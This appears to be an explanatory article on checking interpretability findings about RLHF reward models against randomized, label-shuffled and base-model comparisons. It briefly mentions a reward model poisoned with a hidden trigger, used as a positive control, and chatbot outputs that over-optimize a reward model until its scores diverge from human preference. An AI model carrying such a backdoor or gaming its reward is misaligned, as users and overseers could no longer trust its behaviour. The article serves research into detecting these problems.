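# Testing claims about reward model internals against randomized models

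## What a reward model is and what a randomized copy can show

A reward model is a neural network that takes a text, usually a prompt and a response to it, and returns a single number, called the score. Developers train it on records of human choices so that the responses people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They then use the score as the training signal for another model, typically a chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some reward models score the behaviour of a simulated or physical agent instead of text.

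Since this training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, it matters what the reward model has learned. Many researchers look inside the network to find out, studying the words that change the score, particular layers, or the activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to a score). Such findings are easy to produce but hard to interpret, because a method that finds "a preference for honesty" in a reward model might find the same thing in a network whose training involved no human choices. Researchers can check by running the same analysis on such a network and comparing the results.

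### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the shortest lists gave six pairs and the longest gave 36. These labels are a noisy training signal, since the contractors who supplied them agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

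The standard way to turn pairs into training is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step. Each response has a hidden strength e^r, where r is its score, and the probability that a judge picks the chosen response is its share of the two strengths. Dividing through leaves a function of the score difference alone:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

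Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In an invented example, the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The loss would also be about four and a half times steeper, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly have the strongest effect on training.

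Adding 10 to the scores of two answers doesn't change the difference between them, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT researchers shifted theirs so that the demonstration answers written by their contractors averaged 0. For anyone studying the internals, the quantity to explain is therefore the difference between two scores, since a score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own.

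### From a language model to a score

Almost nobody trains a reward model from nothing. Developers start with a language model that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of that network is the backbone, which turns text into activations. On top sits an output layer that converts the last activation into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers remove this layer and put a reward head in its place, a single linear layer with weight vector w_r and bias b:

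r = w_r·h + b

Here h is the backbone's final activation at the last token of the response. The loss uses only the output at that token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all earlier tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 entries, so the head has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and a bias). The rest of the network is initialized from a language model.

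The head starts with random weights. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes adding "a randomly initialized linear head" to a model that could already write summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reconstruction of that work, specifies that the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d+1), where d is the length of h. Before preference training, such a reward model can therefore already process text well, but its scores are arbitrary. Training then adjusts the head and usually the backbone too.

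A linear head has a convenient consequence. Inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as simply the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer makes two additions, one from its attention part, which moves information between token positions, and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, multiplies w_r through that sum:

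r = w_r·h_embed + Σ over layers (w_r·attn + w_r·mlp) + b

A model with 32 layers has 65 terms and a bias. In the open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for one preference pair about helpfulness, the term for the last MLP was 5.60 reward units and the term for the MLP before it was 1.90.

The split must account for layer normalization, in which transformers rescale the residual stream just before the head. The size of the rescaling depends on the input, but for any single input it is one fixed factor. An analyst can apply that factor, along with the normalization step's fixed weights, to every term, and the terms then add up to the score exactly. If the analyst leaves the rescaling out, as Nadaf does when projecting intermediate layers onto w_r, the terms' sizes are only approximate.

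The exactness can also mislead, because it holds for any weights. It follows from the addition inside the network and the linearity of the head. If the backbone and head are filled with random numbers, the score is still exactly the sum of 65 terms and a bias.

### Four kinds of claim

Attribution divides a score among the inputs or components that produced it. The decomposition above does this for layers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) did it for inputs, using SHAP and LIME, two common tools that estimate each input's share of an output. Its reward model takes measurements such as response length and toxicity alongside the text. A component's share of the score is distinct from its causal effect, which researchers measure by activation patching. They replace the component's activation with its activation from another input and record how much the score changes.

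A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a response is harmful. If the probe predicts the label well, the activations contain information about it, but the reward model's score may not depend on that information.

A direction is a vector in activation space meant to represent a concept, and a claim about a neuron applies the same idea to a single coordinate. The usual evidence is that texts with more of the concept lie further along the vector, or that the vector points partly the same way as w_r. Nadaf derived a direction for "agreement" from contrasting texts and found a cosine of 0.34 between it and the Skywork model's w_r, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

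A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction d_i, and at the last layer w_r·d_i is how much one unit of that feature raises or lowers the score. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use SAEs on reward heads that they split into a part common to all users and a part for each individual. They first checked that their method recovers individual preferences they had planted in synthetic data. This is a positive control, which shows that a method can find preferences that exist. A randomized model can be used to test whether a method also finds preferences where there are none.

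### What the comparison tests

If a structure in a reward model reflects learned preferences, then learning those preferences produced it. The structure should therefore be absent, or at least weaker, in a model that did not learn them. A comparison model is any model that a researcher analyses alongside the reward model to test this prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues developed this kind of test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using networks with random weights and networks trained on shuffled labels.

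Their simplest illustration is the function f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2. One way to explain its output is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Here the gradient is (w1, w2). If training produced the weights (3, −1), the explanation is (3, −1), and if those weights are replaced with random ones, say (−0.4, 0.7), the explanation becomes (−0.4, 0.7). Because the explanation changes with the weights, it can carry information about what the model learned in training.

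An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It doesn't use the classifier, so its output is the same whatever the classifier's weights are. Yet an edge map of a bird, shown next to a classifier's label "bird", looks like an explanation, because people expect the evidence to be in the bird's outline. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in such cases.

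Many methods fall between these two. One common form of attribution multiplies each weight by its input. For the input (10, 0.1), the trained weights give 30 and −0.1, and the random ones give −4 and 0.07. The large term changes sign, but x1 accounts for more than 98% of the total magnitude in both cases, so the finding that x1 matters most comes from the input. The per-component terms of a reward model have the same form, a weight vector times whatever the layer wrote into the residual stream, so a layer that writes long vectors will tend to receive a large term under almost any w_r. The figure of 5.60 for the last MLP may reflect learned preferences or the length of the vector, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

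If the randomized copy gives the same result as the reward model, the result is not evidence of learned preferences, although the reward model may still contain preferences that the method missed. If the results differ, the claim has passed one test, but the difference may not come from preferences. A network with random weights processes language badly, so almost any linguistic structure will be weaker in it, including structure unrelated to preferences.

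### Three sources of a finding

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how close a reward model's representation of an example lay to the typical point for each of several kinds of preference, such as harmlessness. The representation of the query "How to make a pipe bomb?" tended to lie close to the harmlessness point, and the paper cites this match with human intuition as support for its method. But this result could have come about in three quite different ways.

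A pattern in a reward model's activations could come from the architecture and the input text. Queries about bombs share words, and even an untrained transformer turns different words into different activations. Response length is also present in the input before any learning happens. Length is easy to misinterpret because reward models often do score longer responses higher. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model scored an improved summary higher only 62.6% of the time when it was also shorter, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A probe that reads length from the activations would not be evidence of this bias, since length is already in the input.

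Pretraining is the second candidate. Before any preference training, the base model has processed a great deal of text about weapons and danger, and it may well have grouped such queries already. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma language model with the same preference data and settings. They then had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The same split appears in the word probabilities of the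 original language models. Because both reward models were trained on the same human choices, the difference between them has to come from their base models.

When people say that a reward model "learned to value" something, they usually have only the third source, preference training, in mind. Comparison models separate its contribution from the others by leaving out stages of training. A network with random weights throughout has only the architecture and the text, while a pretrained backbone with an untrained head also has the pretraining. The contributions need not be additive, because preference training often strengthens something that pretraining supplied.

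If a reward model scores "freedom" above "love", training a chatbot against it will push the chatbot toward that preference, regardless of where the ranking came from. An auditor who only wants to predict this effect can look at the scores, but one who has to decide what to do about it also needs to know the source. If preference training introduced an unwanted preference, the remedy is to relabel the preference pairs or collect better ones. A preference inherited from pretraining may persist despite new labels. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma, and in an exploratory run with Qwen, a third model family, that amount did not close the gap with either of the other two. For an inherited preference, a different base model may be the better remedy. If the structure also appears in a network with random weights, the finding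 gives no reason to change the reward model, and the auditor needs another method.

An auditor should find this out before the reward model is used for training. In the summarization work, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization human judges liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One such training run for a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. An auditor who approves a reward model before training relies on the method's output being different when something is wrong. If the output is the same for any weights, it will look as reassuring for a bad reward model as for a good one.

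## Choosing and building the randomized model

A comparison model should lack the learned content that a claim is about and match the reward model in everything else. Statisticians would call this a null model, or null, meaning a system that lacks the effect by construction. No model meets this standard perfectly. Even training on shuffled labels, which removes a preference for honest answers, also removes a bias towards long ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, lists many of the options and emphasizes that each one tests a different explanation. The options below are ordered from models that keep almost nothing of the reward model to models that keep nearly all of it.

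### Random weights throughout

The simplest comparison model is a fresh initialization. A researcher builds the network from its configuration file, which records the number and width of the layers, and has the software generate random weights instead of loading the trained ones. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the developers also published the weights from before the first training step. Either way, the model takes minutes to make, and most of the added work is running the analysis once more. The model keeps the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so researchers can use it to rule out the explanation that these two, applied to the input text, produce the finding.

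A random-weight model can rule out little more than the possibility that the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout explain a result without training. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded human brain responses, uses random-weight models to test whether training adds predictive power beyond those three, and calls them "a matched reference, not a permutation null". To find out which training content matters, the paper compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on code, using the same training procedure and evaluation for both. For reward models, the equivalent of that second comparison is a comparison with a label-shuffled model.

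Training also changes the size of the weights, and a fresh initialization discards that change. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by drawing new values for every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. These matched versions came closer to the trained model than the published step-0 weights did on several measures, and the researchers suspect that the size of the parameters is the reason. A researcher who uses only a fresh initialization may therefore mistake a difference in scale for something learned. Matching takes no more work than fresh initialization, since the software only has to read the trained weights once.

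Random weights that match a trained matrix's mean and variance preserve its overall scale but not its few very large entries. Shuffling the trained matrix's entries instead keeps all the values and randomizes only their positions.

Heap and colleagues also built a version that keeps the trained embeddings, the table of vectors that stand for the tokens, and randomizes the rest. These vectors come from pretraining and already carry a good deal of meaning. In *The Dead Salmons*, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after all the randomized layers. The pretrained model clearly exceeded this baseline only in its final layers. The grouping of harmful queries described earlier could likewise come from the embeddings. If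 it is much weaker with trained embeddings and random layers, the embeddings alone don't explain it.

In another variant, which tests only the method, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the vector no longer identified the token. A method that still finds interpretable structure under these conditions would find it in any model.

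### Re-initializing blocks and rotating activations

Many claims are about a specific part of the network, such as "the preference for safety forms in layer 20". To test such a claim, a researcher can re-initialize single blocks (one layer's attention and MLP) and leave the rest of the trained model intact. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the top layer, then the next one down as well, until nothing trained remained. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. In a reward model, the cascade starts at the reward head.

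Neither version needs training. A researcher who has stored the activations at every layer only has to recompute the network from the changed block upwards. For a model with 32 blocks, running all 32 single-block versions this way takes as much compute as 16.5 full passes over the data.

The residual stream makes these results harder to interpret, because a re-initialized block leaves the lower blocks' output in place and adds noise to it. If the structure is still there after a researcher re-initializes block 20, then block 20 is not its only source, and a claim that locates the structure there is too strong. If the structure disappears, block 20 may have produced it, but the noise may also have disrupted the blocks above. Repeating the test with neighbouring blocks helps to tell these explanations apart, because a general disruption will show up there too.

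A researcher can test claims about single neurons or about the reward head's weight vector w_r with even less compute by multiplying all the activations at one layer by a random orthogonal matrix. If the activations are already stored, this takes one matrix multiplication. The rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations but randomizes their positions relative to the individual coordinates and to w_r. If a neuron seems to represent honesty but the coordinates of the rotated activations look just as meaningful, there is nothing special about that neuron.

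Random rotation doesn't work as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and reach the same accuracy. It is also an easy null to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how closely an attention head's output points along its own token's value vector, which is the vector the head passes on from that token. In Pythia-6.9B the average cosine was 0.340. When they replaced the value vector with one from a random earlier token in the same text, the cosine was still 0.198, or 58% of the original, because activations in these models share a background direction that makes unrelated vectors look related. A random rotation would have put the baseline near zero, so the whole 0.340 would have looked like a real effect.

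### The pretrained backbone with a random head, and the base model

A random-head model is a reward model before preference training, so a researcher who trains a reward model can save a copy before the first step. For a published reward model, the researcher loads the language model it started from and adds a randomly initialized head. With the initialization described earlier, a head for activations with 4,096 entries has weights with a standard deviation of 0.0156 and a length of about 1. The trained w_r may have a different length, and rescaling the random head to match makes the attributions comparable.

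Testing additional random heads takes very little compute. The backbone's final activations don't depend on the head, so after one pass over the data, each new head requires only one dot product per response, and a researcher can draw thousands. Their results form a distribution for the pretrained network read in an arbitrary direction. If a finding about the score lies well outside this distribution, pretraining plus an arbitrary readout does not explain it.

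Random reward heads order preference pairs correctly 50% of the time on average, because each possible head is as likely to be drawn as its exact opposite. A single head can still score far above or below 50%, because the chosen and rejected responses often differ in some direction that the backbone represents strongly.

The base model has the same backbone as the randomized model but no head. The two are therefore equivalent for methods that use only activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and the comparison takes one pass over the data. If a structure is much weaker in the base model, pretraining alone did not produce it.

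If a method explains a score, the base model needs a head to produce one. A linear head can be trained on the frozen backbone. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) builds its reward models this way, from an intermediate layer of a frozen vision-language model, and they outperform the same model used as an untrained judge. Because such a head has learned preferences, it cannot serve as a null for the claim that the score reflects preferences, but it can help test the narrower claim that preference training changed the backbone. A researcher could also move the reward model's trained head onto the base backbone, but the head and backbone adapted to each other in training, so a poor result might only reflect the mismatch.

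The right base model is the exact checkpoint from which preference training started. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions and found that the starting model's training stage affects performance. Reward models built on Tulu 3 performed differently from those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, although both derive from the same pretrained Llama. Many starting checkpoints have already had some preference training as chatbots, so a researcher who needs a base model without any must go back to the pretrained version.

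### Shuffled labels

A label-shuffled model is trained the same way as the reward model, on the same pairs of texts, except that a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as chosen. It has the same architecture and pretraining, sees the same responses and goes through thousands of weight updates, but its labels carry no information about which response people preferred. This makes it the closest comparison for most claims about learned preferences. It also takes the most compute, since each random draw of labels requires a full training run.

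The loss function shows what such training does. Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. If the coin makes A the chosen response, the loss is −log sigmoid(d), and if it picks B, the loss is −log sigmoid(−d). The expected loss is the average:

expected loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d)

With coin-flip labels, the slope of the average loss is sigmoid(d) − ½, where d is the difference between the two responses' scores. The slope is zero only at d = 0, where the loss reaches its minimum of ln 2 = 0.693, so a model does best by giving both responses the same score. For the pair in the earlier example, with its gap of 1.5, the average loss is 0.95.

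During a single pass over the data, the model trains on each pair once and cannot predict the coin flip. At d = 0, each pair pushes the score difference up or down with a slope of ½, but the pushes largely cancel because they have no consistent direction. The model therefore stays near its starting point, with score differences close to zero.

By contrast, a network that makes repeated passes over the same shuffled labels can lower its loss by memorizing them. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on permuted labels until the classifiers got more than 95% of the training labels right, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The internals of a memorizing network can differ a great deal from those of one that training hardly changed, so a researcher should copy the reward model's training schedule. *RewardBench 2* describes one pass as the traditional standard, chosen to avoid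 overfitting, but eight of its eighteen best models were trained for two. Randomizing the labels again before each pass gives the same number of updates with less memorization.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained the closest models to these in the literature. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (three seeds) on 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with one pass per run and between 0 and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 50% at random is the same as flipping a coin for each pair. At 50%, accuracy on held-out pairs fell to chance and the score differences centred on zero, as the calculation predicts.

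The shuffled model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the response, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The Pearson correlation was 0.15, close to the 0.16 for the model with clean labels, so the link with length survived the shuffling. Wu presents the result as growth from 0.16 to 0.39, but that compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. The link might come from the backbone, which testing a random-head model would show, or from the training. In either case, a researcher who finds a length component in a reward model cannot assume that it came from the human choices.

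Training on random feedback can also change a model more than one would expect from updates that cancel out. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, on identical answers to arithmetic problems with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier checkpoint's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later one's by 4.5, with the later checkpoint's best run rising from 13.5% to 80.0%. This was reinforcement learning on written answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models, but it is a reason to measure how far a label-shuffled model has moved from its starting point.

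A good shuffle reassigns the labels and changes nothing else. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) notes that its own control used newly drawn random scores, which did not have the same spread or ties as the real ones, and recommends permuting the real scores among the responses to each prompt instead. The same applies to preference data that come from rankings. If a researcher decides by coin toss whether to flip each pair, any three responses will form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) a quarter of the time, which no set of scores can satisfy. Permuting the ranking within each prompt avoids this.

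*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses such controls to study language models trained on responses weighted by human preference. For each setting, it adds ten controls with the same weights randomly reassigned among the responses to a prompt. The real weights widened the margin between preferred and other responses more than any of the forty reassignments did. They also made the models worse at predicting human-written responses, but every reassignment had at least as large an effect. Without the controls, that loss could easily have been attributed to the content of the preferences.

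Shuffling removes every regularity in the labels, even simple ones. If people chose the longer response 60% of the time, the label-shuffled model can't learn this pattern, so a finding that appears in the original reward model but not in the shuffled one may reflect only length. When length could explain the finding, a researcher can instead assign labels at random but have the longer response win as often as it did with people, so that the model can learn only about length.

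As of December 2026, no published interpretability study appears to train label-shuffled or re-initialized reward models. Wu measured scores and surface features of the text, not the networks' internals. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model for five epochs (passes over the data) on random labels, and reports accuracies of 0.532 and 0.452 on two benchmarks where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy on clean pairs cannot show whether a network stayed near its start or memorized noise. *SAFER* (2025) is the closest interpretability study. It uses sparse autoencoder features to select preference pairs, alters those pairs, and trains new reward models on them, with a baseline that selects pairs at random. But it evaluates the new models by their benchmark scores.

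### Inverted and partly flipped labels

Flipping every label does not remove any information from the labels. Reversing the sign of w_r and b in a reward model reverses every score and every score difference, so the negated model has the same loss on the inverted labels as the original had on the real ones. The best model for the inverted labels is therefore the negation of the best model for the real ones. The two can have identical backbones, so a probe finds the same information in both, and each component's share of the score has the same magnitude with the opposite sign. An analysis that compares only magnitudes would find no difference between the "randomized" model and the real one, and a researcher might wrongly discard a sound finding.

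An inverted model is useful for checking signs. If a method is supposed to show which words raise the score, its output should reverse when the labels are reversed.

Flipping some of the labels weakens the preferences by a known amount. Suppose that people prefer response A with probability q. The slope of the expected loss is then sigmoid(d) − q, and the best score difference is

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

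For a pair where people prefer A 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the best difference is ln 9 = 2.20. If a researcher flips a share s of all labels, the probability that the label favours A becomes q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. Flipping a quarter of the labels gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which lowers the best difference to 0.85. The table gives more values for the same pair, calculated from the formula rather than measured.

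| Share of labels flipped | Probability that the label favours A | Best score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

A researcher can train a series of models with different shares of the preference labels swapped, then check whether a finding weakens as the learned preferences do. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much the preferences have weakened, because the better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. In Wu's experiments with DeBERTa, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score difference between the better and worse responses was far more sensitive, falling by half when 16.3% of the labels were swapped.

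Under the formula, the best difference halves by the time a quarter of the labels are flipped, whatever the value of q. For Gemma-2-2B, the halfway point came later, at 32.6%. Real reward models evidently don't always reach the optimum, perhaps because one training pass is too short, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Papers count corrupted labels differently. Wu's 50% means that half the labels are wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 50% means that half are arbitrary. For simple two-way choices, an arbitrary label is right half the time, so only about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. This explains why that paper's model still scored 0.757 on the first benchmark, compared with 0.843 for clean labels, while Wu's models were at chance.

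### Partly trained checkpoints

Earlier versions of the reward model itself keep more of its properties than other comparison models do. If the developers saved checkpoints, the only extra work is the analysis. *SAFER*, for example, saved its reward models every 100 steps. A checkpoint from early in training can't serve as a strict null because it has already been trained on some preferences. But if a structure reflects learned preferences, it should grow as accuracy on held-out pairs improves. A structure that is complete after 100 steps, while accuracy is still rising, needs another explanation.

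Growth over time is weak evidence on its own, because weight updates accumulate whatever the labels are. A comparison with a label-shuffled model trained for the same number of steps is stronger. Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal internals. In work by Mao and colleagues, two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but under the same training their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

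### Construction faults

The most common problem in building a randomized model is a change of scale, which can invalidate the comparison. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), a study of models that predict sequences of choices, used fully random transformers as a control and points out that replacing the trained weights also changed the strength of the network's responses, so the control did not isolate the architecture. Reward models trained on shuffled labels have a narrower range of scores, and each component contributes less to the score as a result. Comparing raw magnitudes will then show differences everywhere that look learned but only reflect scale. Dividing each contribution by the standard deviation of the model's own score differences removes this effect, and plotting the length of the activation vectors at each layer shows whether the backbones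 are comparable.

In extreme cases, a random network may give nearly the same score to every response, so that correlations reflect rounding errors and percentages of the score difference become extremely large. Checking the spread of scores before the analysis takes seconds and can reveal this problem. Some measures lose their meaning even when the scores vary enough. Heap and colleagues note that one standard test of sparse autoencoders, which measures how much of the language model's prediction ability survives a reconstruction, makes sense only for the trained model, since a randomized one predicts badly to begin with.

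A single seed is risky for every model on the list, as the range of results from Mao and colleagues shows. The choice-prediction study used three seeds in each of seven settings and kept all 21 random transformers. When comparing trained models, it helps to pair the seeds. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a small language model with eight seeds. Within each seed, all three versions had the same initial weights and saw the same text in the same order, so differences between them came from the change under study. They could detect a change in loss of about 0.002. All 24 runs cost $15.58 in total, although the model had only 51 million parameters. A reward model and its label-shuffled partner should likewise start with the same head and see the training pairs in the same order. The number of draws a conclusion needs depends on the statistics of the final decision.

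The reward head can also be lost without any error. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page for PEFT, a widely used library for such training, explains that the new head may not be saved unless the user lists it among the modules to save. PEFT tries to set this automatically but can't guarantee the right setting for every model. If the head wasn't saved, the software attaches a different random head the next time someone loads the model, "resulting in completely different results". It warns that `score.weight` is "newly initialized", but users learn to ignore this warning because it also appears for correctly saved models, where the base model loads before the trained weights.

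A researcher with this fault analyses a trained backbone with a random head, believing it is the reward model. Any finding about the score will then look no better than in the random-head comparison, and the researcher may conclude that the method failed. Hugging Face recommends validating a model after loading. Nadaf did so before the *reward-lens* analyses, and the two reward models ordered 93.5% and 94.2% of a set of known pairs correctly. Since a random head can reach a respectable accuracy by luck, a useful second check is to load the model twice with different seeds and see whether the scores match, as they will with a trained head.

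Software can also change the wrong part of the network. Basavaraj and Kumar warn that code may mix up the order of the attention heads without raising an error, because the arrays keep their shape. They rebuilt each head's output from its stored parts and compared it with the original. The relative error was 0.0002 when the layout was right and about 1.4 or 1.5 when they deliberately scrambled it.

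A positive control guards against the opposite mistake, using a test too insensitive to tell models apart. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a publicly available reward model poisoned with a hidden trigger, which reversed 92.5% of the preferences the model had initially got right. If the comparison can't detect a planted preference this strong, its failure to detect others is only weak evidence that they are absent.

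### From claim to comparison model

The table is organized by the claim a researcher wants to make. Where it lists two randomized models for a claim, the one that requires fewer resources comes first, and a finding that fails against the first doesn't need to be tested against the second.

| Claim about the reward model | Comparison model | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| These words or components carry the score | Random weights matched to the trained ones, then label-shuffled model | Input text and activation size; effects of training on any labels |
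| The preference forms in this layer | Re-initialized block, with neighbouring blocks for comparison | Other layers supply the structure |
| The activations contain this concept because the network computes it | Random weights with trained embeddings | Word vectors alone |
| Preference training put the concept there | Base model, then label-shuffled model | Pretraining; effects of training on any labels |
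| This single neuron stands for the concept | Random rotation, then base model | Any coordinate would look as meaningful; pretraining |
| This direction or feature raises the score | Many random heads, then label-shuffled model | An arbitrary readout of the pretrained backbone; effects of training on any labels |
| The model learned a preference for quality, not length | Model trained on labels that keep only the length pattern | Length bias in the human choices |
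| The structure grew as the model learned preferences | Partly trained checkpoints, then label-shuffled model at the same steps | Structure present from the start; accumulated weight changes |

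## What the pretrained model already supplies

A reward model can differ from a re-initialized model because of any part of its training, including pretraining, but it differs from its base model only because of preference training. A difference from the base model is therefore much better evidence of what preference training changed, though much harder to find.

Suppose a probe identifies the preferred response in 79% of pairs from a preference-trained model's activations, 77% from the base model's, and 55% from a re-initialized model's. Preference training then adds only 2 points over the base model, but if we compared the trained model only with the re-initialized one, it would seem to add 24. The 55% is invented, but the other two figures are close to what researchers measured in 2026 on one dataset.

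### Scoring words as answers

Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma is the most detailed study of what reward models inherit from their base models. Its method, exhaustive token search, scores every token in the vocabulary, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In the earlier work that introduced the method, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in the differences between ten reward models' token rankings.

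To connect such rankings to values, the researchers used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The "Big Two" list covers agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers scored the listed words with ten reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a public benchmark, using 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst.

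For the "best" questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two groups overlap a great deal. If the ranks followed two bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time (calculated from d, not reported in the study). The difference is easier to see among the top answers, which matter most when a chatbot trains against the scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

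The "worst" questions serve as a control. If Llama-based models gave high scores to words like "freedom" in any context, they would also rank them high as the worst thing in the world. Instead, the order reversed, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. It also reversed for care words but not for authority, loyalty or sanctity words, so the differences in those three groups may come from a general tendency to score certain words higher.

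The published Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models also differ in size and training recipe, so comparing them can't by itself isolate the base model's influence. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference in the language models

If the base models are the source, the difference should appear before any reward model is trained. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the Big Two nouns as answers to the same questions. Both the chat versions and the purely pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for "worst" questions. The pretrained result matters because further training could have introduced the difference in the chat versions.

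The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. In its ideal form, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the probability of answer y to question x according to its reward r:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₁ is the probability before training and π₂ the probability after it. The constant β controls how far the model may move, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

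r(x,y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also works when π₂ was not trained from π₁, because any two language models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the highest-scoring answers are those that training would have to make more likely to turn Gemma into Llama.

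In practice the raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Take a junk token to which Gemma assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama 10⁻⁹. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a plausible answer with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, it is only 1.6. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

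score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

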